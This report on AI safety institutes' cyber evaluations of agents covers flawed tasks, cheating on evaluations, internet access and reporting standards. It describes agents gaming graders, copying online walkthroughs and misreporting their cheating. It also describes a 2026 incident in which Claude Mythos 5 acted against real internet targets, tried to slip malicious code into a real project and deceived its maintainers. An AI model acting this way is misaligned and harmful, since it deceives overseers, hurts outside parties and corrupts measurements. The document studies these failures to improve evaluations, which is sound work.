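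The Network has since used some of these lessons. Its 2026 guide recommends doing small trial runs and reading transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. The guide does not cover agent tests, though it says many of its practices apply to them. In July 2026 AISI said the Network's next guidance would focus particularly on agents. Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises up to October 2026 and found none after the third.

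## Faulty tasks, cheating and internet access

The broken puzzles in the joint exercise caused failures that provided little evidence about the agents' ability. Test results can also overstate an agent's ability, when it gets credit for a task without using the skill that the testers wanted to measure.

| What happened | Recorded as | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| No agent could solve the task as set | failure | too low |
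| The agent refused, or a tool didn't work | failure | too low |
| The agent found the answer during the test | success | too high |
| The agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task | success | too high |
| The model had seen the answer in training | success | too high |

Unsolvable tasks lower every model's score and make the models look closer together. Suppose two models would solve 80% and 60% of 100 puzzles, but 10 are broken. If those 10 are typical of the set, the models score 72% and 54%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, but the ranking stays the same. Errors that raise scores are more likely to change the ranking, because some models take shortcuts more often than others.

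### Cheating in CAISI's tests

In late 2025, CAISI searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. According to CAISI's *Background*, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong, because the measurement is invalid either way.

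Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information during the test that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring program without solving the intended task.

CAISI found solution contamination in 0.3% of attempts at the Cybench puzzles. People had published walkthroughs of many of these puzzles, and some agents found them online and copied the flag. CAISI found only four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by the nine other models in the analysis, so the error favoured two of the more capable models. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one solution in a settings file that the agents could read.

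Grader gaming was more common on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at 4.8% of attempts. The agent had to exploit a known flaw and prove it by causing a particular effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Some agents overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw, and the scoring program counted that as a success. Several models did this on the same tasks, which suggests the fault lay mainly in how those tasks checked for success. The analysis covered only 15 tasks, so a model that could always use the loophole in one of them would gain 6.7 percentage points. That is more than the gap of about one point between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on CVE-Bench in CAISI's 2025 comparison.

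Unsuccessful shortcuts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. A failed shortcut may lower a score slightly, because it uses tokens that the agent could have spent on the puzzle.

### Finding cheating in transcripts

CAISI had AI models review the transcripts because reading every one would take people too long, and spot checks can easily miss something that happens in 0.3% of attempts. People then checked each case of successful cheating before it was counted. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how it developed the method.

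CAISI deliberately made its first AI reviewers oversensitive. For example, it could tell them to mark every internet search, then have staff read the marked transcripts and refine the rules. Several models reviewed each transcript independently, and their disagreements helped CAISI find unclear rules. The reviewers also became more reliable when they had the intended solution. Without it, a reviewer can mistake an honest success for a shortcut, because flags turn up in so many odd places.

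AISI has worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool for reviewing transcripts of AI agent evaluations. CAISI contributed to the tool's design and to a paper on the subject with AISI and other testers, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

When testers find that an agent succeeded by cheating, they have to decide how to count the attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 5 of those successes came from cheating. Counting the 5 as successes gives a success rate of 40%, counting them as failures gives 35%, and discarding them gives 35 out of 95, or 37%. The rate without cheating would probably be between 35% and 40%, because the agent might have solved some of those five tasks properly. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts if they are rare and, if they are common, adding an automatic check that marks them as failures.

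Removing the shortcut before the test is better. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench didn't say that the agent had to use the specified flaw. They also banned looking up any other information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The omission could raise scores and the ban could lower them, at least for models that followed it. CAISI rewrote the instructions on both points and planned to adopt a newer version of CVE-Bench, in which the developers had closed several loopholes.

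### Attempted cheating in AISI's tests

AISI counts attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut outside a task's scope or against its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did this at least sometimes.

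GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so these rates represent about 67 and 37 runs. The rates can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3% and 4.8%, which count only successful cheating.

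AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often, and suggests that a model's training matters more than its ability. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more on versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because cheating was the only way to pass the impossible tasks, and AISI's study of five models could easily have missed a moderate trend.

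Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so testers need to look at what the agent did.

AISI says that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised the results. That assurance depends on the reviewers recognising every shortcut, and the review takes time that testers may not have before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

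### Answers in the training data

Transcripts are less useful for detecting contamination of the training data. If an agent looks up a walkthrough, the transcript records the search, but an agent that remembers the walkthrough from training may just seem to be good at the puzzle. Agents can still use walkthroughs they remember when internet access is cut off, though they can't search for new ones.

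CAISI's results suggest that the models hadn't memorised the Cybench flags, since their guesses never worked. But a model could have learned in training which weakness to look for without memorising the exact flag, and finding the weakness takes most of the effort in some puzzles. The problem gets worse as the puzzles age, because each new model may have trained on more discussion of them.

The usual remedy is to use held-out tasks, which testers keep private, as AISI does with its puzzles and CAISI with PortBench. However, outsiders can't check these tasks, as in the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro. With public benchmarks, users can do some of this checking. When users of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, discovered that agents could look ahead to later versions of the code, they could search its public transcripts to see how many past results were affected. Nobody outside AISI can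 do the same for its private puzzles. If one has a wrong file name, as an InterCode puzzle did, the error may keep lowering scores until AISI's staff notice.

Testers can reduce this drawback without publishing everything. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks. An institute that can't share any could still publish its settings and explain how it checked for cheating. Outsiders could then judge the method, though they would still have to trust the institute about individual tasks.

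### Deciding whether to allow internet access

Internet access makes a cyber test more realistic, because real attackers look things up and download tools. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software. On cyber tasks they also read documentation and used a public database of factored numbers, which can help with cryptography puzzles. A fully offline test can understate an agent's ability, because the agent may fail tasks it could solve with these resources.

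But the internet also contains the answers to many public tasks. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, found that some models looked up benchmark answers. When it blocked the models' access to Hugging Face, the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

Whether searching the internet counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. Someone attacking a company can look up a published flaw in its software, so it is realistic for an agent to do the same. But an agent that finds a walkthrough of the test, including the flag, has help that no attacker would have against a company's own network.

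As a compromise, CAISI now runs coding tests offline but allows agents in cyber tests to install software and visit a list of approved websites. The list has to include everything a capable agent could legitimately need, which is hard to predict, so CAISI planned to keep monitoring which sites agents try to reach.

AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber tests until the summer of 2026. They could therefore look up published answers and reach real people and companies.

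### AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

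The agents didn't break out of the test environment. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters, as in its other capability tests. The network didn't restrict the agents to the simulated target, so the test relied on them to stay within its scope. The instructions didn't help much, because AISI hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

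In *Incident Report*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) criticised this set-up. He was most surprised by the lack of network restrictions, and thought attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising without them or the filters. AISI says it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models but didn't reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

AISI had already seen a related problem. Its July study of cheating describes an earlier cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert. AISI then strengthened its own systems, but that wouldn't have protected anyone else on the internet.

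Some of the July tasks also had configuration mistakes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions sometimes declared part of the network off limits even though the intended solution required it. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions. Such mistakes can encourage unwanted behaviour and also make scores misleading, because an agent that obeys the instructions is bound to fail and will look less capable than one that ignores them, which may succeed.

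AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push agents towards more extreme solutions. But the mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because in some runs agents acted outside the scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

One agent left material online for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used it. Attempts that build on earlier ones aren't independent, so the success rate may be too high and its margin of error too small.

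AISI detected the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the agents sooner.

### What the agents took to be real

AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. When it published its first report, it also couldn't tell to what extent the agents believed they were still in a fictional scenario. This affects how to interpret their behaviour, because deceiving a simulated person might be part of the exercise.

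A follow-up in October made that excuse less convincing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

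Newer models did much better, but the reason is unclear. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Either way, testers can't rely on a model to tell which parts of its environment are real.

### Changes since the incident

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three main changes:

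- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and the ranges have tighter controls on what agents can reach.
- Live monitoring can flag or block actions outside a test's scope.
- Staff check that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route.

At the start of October, AISI said it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The third change should also make scores more accurate, because it catches unsolvable tasks before they count as failures.

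AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR doesn't appear to have published that review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the same month, is about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models entered real companies' systems during cyber tests. In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told they were offline, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

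The new restrictions could make AISI's new results harder to compare with its older ones. A model that can reach only a few approved sites may score lower than an equally capable model that had access to the whole internet. AISI could measure the difference by testing the same model twice, once with the restrictions and once with unrestricted access to a simulated internet.

Developers may also set stricter terms for closed-weight models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI planned to review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access. A developer can limit internet access as a condition of testing its closed-weight model, but it cannot do this for an open-weight model that the institute runs itself. To keep the comparison fair, the institute would have to apply the same limits to both models.

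## Comparing results from different institutes

Few governments can test every new model themselves, so most will have to rely partly on other institutes' results. Suppose Australia's institute tests a new open-weight model on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and gets a score of 30%. The institute wants to know whether the model is better at exploiting flaws than GLM-5.2, which CAISI scored at 21.4%. The two scores are comparable only if the institutes produced them in similar ways.

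### What has to accompany a score

CAISI calculated its score from a set of logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the guide to automated tests described earlier, advises testers to keep these logs in full. They should also record the model version, the provider, the prompts, the scoring settings and the code's commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the software. Each run should be labelled to keep debugging runs out of the final result.

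Institutes leave some of this information out of their reports, and later documents that repeat the score leave out more. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. Six days later, the joint note on Kimi K3 included GLM-5.2 for comparison and listed its score as 24%. The table shows what information each document gives about the ExploitBench score.

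| Item | CAISI's report (21.4%) | Joint note (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 8-bit weights on CAISI's own servers | "GLM-5.2" only |
| Tasks | 41 flaws | 41 flaws |
| Implementation | rebuilt in Inspect, with automatic reminders on | not stated |
| Scaffold | ReAct agent adjusted to match the public version | not stated |
| Budget | 300 messages per flaw | not stated |
| Attempts per flaw | not stated | not stated |
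| Scoring | share of available flags captured | not defined |
| Safeguards | trained refusals on, no filters added | stated only for US models |
| Uncertainty | standard error of 0.9 points | 95% interval, shown on a chart |

CAISI's report should give the number of attempts at each flaw, but it doesn't. The number was probably three, judging by the published standard errors. If all 16 flags apply to each of the 41 flaws, there are 656 flags, and three attempts produce 1,968 results. Treating those results as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2 and 1.1 for each of the three closed models, the same figures CAISI published.

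Comparing results requires knowing whether each budget was set in turns or time, as well as how large it was. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a time limit gives fast services an advantage. They cite another benchmark, ExploitGym, in which some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. If the Australian institute had allowed two hours per flaw instead of 300 turns, its 30% result would partly reflect server speed.

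Two institutes can get different results from the same public benchmark if they implement it differently. Lee and Brumley froze all of ExploitBench's supporting software at a particular date so that anyone who rebuilds the test later gets the same environment. CAISI's version follows the original closely and has AutoNudge, which sends automatic reminders, turned on. On Lee and Brumley's leaderboard in May 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 flags (about 62%) with AutoNudge and 9.55 (about 60%) without it.

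CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, also with AutoNudge, was 57.2%. The gap of almost 5 points could come from the rebuilt software, the way each team averaged its results or a different version of the model. It also gives a rough idea of how much two careful teams' scores can differ on the same public benchmark. The Australian institute's 30% is 8.6 points above GLM-5.2's score, so the new model is probably better, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

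### GLM-5.2's two scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one document and 24% in the other, a difference too large to come from rounding. The Decoder gives the second score as 24.4%, which makes the gap 3 percentage points, or about half a flag per flaw. Neither institute appears to have published an explanation, although they updated the joint note in August.

The difference between the two scores could be due to chance. If each score has a standard error of 0.9 points, two runs of the same test would differ by 3 points or more only about 2% of the time. But results on the same flaw are correlated, so the true standard errors are probably larger, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. Nobody can calculate how much larger they are without knowing the number of attempts.

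The institutes may also have changed the test. They could have run GLM-5.2 again with 16-bit weights, changed the reminders or scored it on its best attempt instead of its average. Lee and Brumley found that coaching an agent partway through a task helped some models and hurt others, so it is hard to predict whether different reminders would raise or lower GLM-5.2's score. If the change affected every model, the other scores in the joint note would be higher too. That is hard to check because UK AISI and CAISI reported the leading American models as an unnamed group, which appears to leave GLM-5.2 as the only model with a named score in both documents.

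The discrepancy matters most to someone who combines scores from the two documents. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points in the joint note. Taking GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's report and Kimi K3's from the joint note gives a lead of 10.8 points, almost 40% larger. The charts are also easy to misread together, because the error bars show one standard error in CAISI's report and a 95% interval in the joint note. The joint note's bars are about twice as long for the same uncertainty, so a reader might think the later result was much less precise.

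### One benchmark name, several tests

CAISI gives reasons for its low scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, but doesn't estimate how much the prompts, scaffold and token budget each contribute. It allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for these problems, half its budget for security puzzles.

Two other details could affect the comparison. CAISI used 489 problems, while the original set has 500. It also describes its score as the percentage of relevant test cases that the model's code passed, while the usual score counts a problem as solved only if the code passes all of them. Code that passes nine of ten tests for a problem gets 90% under CAISI's rule and zero under the usual one. If CAISI's description is literal, its rule should raise its scores, so the differences it lists would have to lower them by even more.

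Without separate estimates, a reader can't convert CAISI's 75.3% for GLM-5.2 into the score another tester would have obtained. It is safer to compare it with CAISI's scores for other models, such as 73.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though a low budget may still lower some models' scores more than others'.

AISI's private puzzles raise a similar problem, because its publications have used sets of 70, 71, 78 and 96 puzzles. Using the 70-puzzle subset in July 2026 was sensible for comparing models over time, but a score on 70 puzzles can't be treated as a score on 96.

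For example, suppose a model solves 95% of the non-expert puzzles, 85% at apprentice level, 60% at practitioner level and 30% at expert level. Its average on AISI's 70 tasks is about 75%. If the 26 missing tasks were evenly divided between the two hardest levels, the same model would average about 67% on the full suite, and someone comparing the two numbers might conclude that it had got worse.

The repeat comparison on the full suite supports the estimated lag. It doesn't show how the extra tasks affected scores, because AISI also raised the token budget.

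### The Mythos Preview retest

A model's name can also cover more than one version. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the cyber range The Last Ones, which the earlier one completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it tied with the earlier checkpoint but ranked below the later one. CAISI's July 2026 table lists "Mythos Preview" without a date or checkpoint, so readers can't tell which of AISI's results to compare it with.

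Ten attempts with each version are enough to confirm only a very large improvement. If the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the later one would need to succeed in at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

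Cooling Tower, which the later checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts, adds some support. If the earlier checkpoint also made ten attempts there and failed them all, and the two versions were equally good, there would be about an 11% chance that all three successes came from the later one. Together, the results from both ranges make a real improvement likely, but they are too few to show how large it was. An institute could reasonably say that the later checkpoint can complete both ranges, but it shouldn't say that the model became twice as good in a month.

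Institutes may soon find it harder to report the number of attempts per task as a single figure. UK AISI has released optstop, a free tool that it says keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This should save money, but one task might then get 4 attempts and another 40, so institutes would need to publish the stopping rule with their scores.

### What secrecy costs

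Testers sometimes leave out details by accident and sometimes withhold them on purpose. Private tasks are hard for outsiders to check, and other institutes can't use them to test other models. For example, if AISI reports that a model solves 60% of its private puzzles, Canada's institute can't run the same puzzles on the next model to compare the two.

Testers still have good reasons to keep their tasks private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives two that apply to cybersecurity. Some test sets contain detailed instructions for attacks, and public tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Because developers can also use published tasks to generate similar ones for training, the institute thinks testers would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially, but it calls the right amount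 an open question. It suggests publishing how testers built and checked a private set, general information about its contents and, where possible, invented examples.

ExploitBench, by contrast, has public code and containers, along with transcripts for all publicly available models, so anyone can check why Claude Haiku 4.5 failed. But the transcripts don't cover Mythos Preview, which wasn't publicly available, so outsiders can't examine the paper's most important result, the 18 flaws on which Mythos Preview gained full control, in the same way.

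A private test is easier to protect when the model has open weights, because the tasks don't have to pass through the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements do too little to protect either side, especially testers. Developers want to protect their weights and trade secrets.

One solution is to bring the model to the hidden data. NIST (2026) has started a voluntary programme that tests AI models on hidden data in a sealed environment, with common measures and scoring. The programme covers many subjects and isn't designed specifically for cyber agents. It should work well for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to trust NIST with the model or provide secure access some other way.

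Results are also harder to compare when the models are unnamed. In the 2025 joint exercise, Seah and colleagues left both cyber agents unnamed to keep attention on methods. But the exercise studied how settings affect scores, and the choice of model is one of those settings.

Institutes never publish some of their results. Developers may let a government test an unreleased model only if it keeps the findings confidential, and a detailed account of how testers defeated the safeguards could help criminals. This secrecy makes the public record lopsided. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but all the model evaluations since 2025 on NIST's list of the centre's recent work are of Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison.

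Institutes can share more with each other than with the public. The Canadian post distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as other governments, and from the developer, who may need to know about every vulnerability to fix it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The two institutes work closely with the leading companies, so they have more information to share, but losing a developer's trust would also harm them more.

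*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) applies the same idea to transcripts. It argues that developers and benchmark creators should, by default, remove sensitive passages and give independent testers controlled access to the rest. An institute trying to understand someone else's score could learn more from even 20 transcripts than from a longer description of the method, because the transcripts would show the actual prompts, reminders, refusals and limits.

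### Three ways of working together

The institutes in the joint exercise used shared code and divided the analysis. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, for example, Singapore ran the main tests and gave the other institutes guides for marking the transcripts, while France and South Korea also tried their own variations. This arrangement lets institutes with little computing power contribute, and it means more people read the transcripts, including native speakers for the language tests.

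When one institute runs a test and the others only analyse its transcripts, a mistake in the set-up may affect all of their findings. In the Network's 2024 pilot, three institutes ran the same mathematics test separately, and their different scores led the institutes to find faults in their set-ups. If only one had run the test, there would have been a single score and no discrepancy to investigate.

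In a joint assessment, two institutes produce a single set of findings. The British and American institutes jointly assessed Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The institutes can combine different strengths, such as AISI's private range and CAISI's experience with ExploitBench, and governments don't have to reconcile two sets of findings.

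A result credited to two institutes was not necessarily obtained by both. The Kimi K3 note attributes the tests to "UK AISI / CAISI" without specifying who ran which, or whether either institute repeated the other's work. The same note contains the unexplained second score for GLM-5.2. The institutes also tested GLM-5.2 separately, and their results agreed on short cyber tasks, which is better evidence than a joint credit would have been.

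Bilateral agreements set the terms for future work and may not produce a score. In May 2026, UK AISI and Australia's institute agreed to collaborate on best practices in testing and share research findings, according to UK AISI's summary. UK AISI's 2024 agreement with the American institute went further, covering joint tests, access to models and staff exchanges. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes a 2024 agreement that includes staff secondments and shared computing resources. UK AISI also published a joint statement with Germany in June 2026.

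These agreements could reduce the problems that secrecy causes, because two institutes that trust each other can exchange private tasks or transcripts. Whether they do so depends on terms that the public summaries don't include. Sharing "research findings" with Australia might mean sending a full set of logs or just an early copy of a report, and the logs would be much more useful to an Australian official trying to interpret a British score.

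### Reporting standards

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. Its voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March.

The United States stayed out of the 2025 joint exercise, but it has helped to shape the guidance that followed. In February, the Network published a list of key practices and open questions, which CAISI (2026) described as reflecting many of its own efforts. The Network's July guide explicitly builds on the American draft.

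The Network's guide asks testers to document:

- the model provider and any known details of how it runs the model
- the sampling settings and level of reasoning
- whether safeguards were on or off, and why, including any jailbreaks used
- the number of attempts and the method of combining them, such as an average or pass@k
- the settings they tried and rejected while tuning the test
- the uncertainty of the result.

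The guide also recommends numbering versions of a test, so that a major change in design gets a new number. If the two documents on GLM-5.2 had included a version number, the number of attempts and the method of combining them, readers could probably have seen whether the test had changed between 8 and 23 July. Results can still differ when the settings are identical. The guide notes that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because a provider processes several customers' requests together.

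Under the guide, scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may understate what another can do. Two institutes can therefore both follow the guide and still publish scores that aren't comparable, because one used identical settings for every model and the other tuned them for each. Institutes also need to publish the purpose of a test with its score.

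The Canadian post sets a shorter minimum for what a report should include: the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. Its discussion of conflicts of interest focuses on the tester's relationship with the developer, but for a government institute the country's interests may matter more, as critics of CAISI's work on Chinese models would argue.

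NIST covers statistics in more detail in a companion document, AI 800-3. It argues that testers should state the statistical model behind their results, and it demonstrates the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. If two institutes did this, they could see whether their margins of error measure the same thing. The margins on GLM-5.2's two scores may measure different things.

None of this fully covers agents. The Network left agent tests out of its guide, partly because they raise extra questions about scaffolds and the isolated computers on which agents work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by the British and American institutes, provides some of the missing guidance. It says an analyst interpreting an agent's logs needs to know the scaffold, the maximum number of steps, whether the agent could start other agents, its tools, its prompts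 and the error messages it received. It is also worth reporting what agents knew about the test, because models may behave differently when they recognise one. In the paper's Cybench test, the agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks but were not explicitly told that they were being evaluated.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to an obligation. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are sound and apply outside the test, as the Network's guide notes. These requirements apply to developers' evaluations under the code, so they don't oblige AISI or CAISI to publish anything.

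A common standard also depends on countries wanting the same thing from it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards in the field as part of the agency's mandate. The other Network members have so far been willing to build on American drafts, but they may be more cautious about adopting a reporting template from an agency with that goal.
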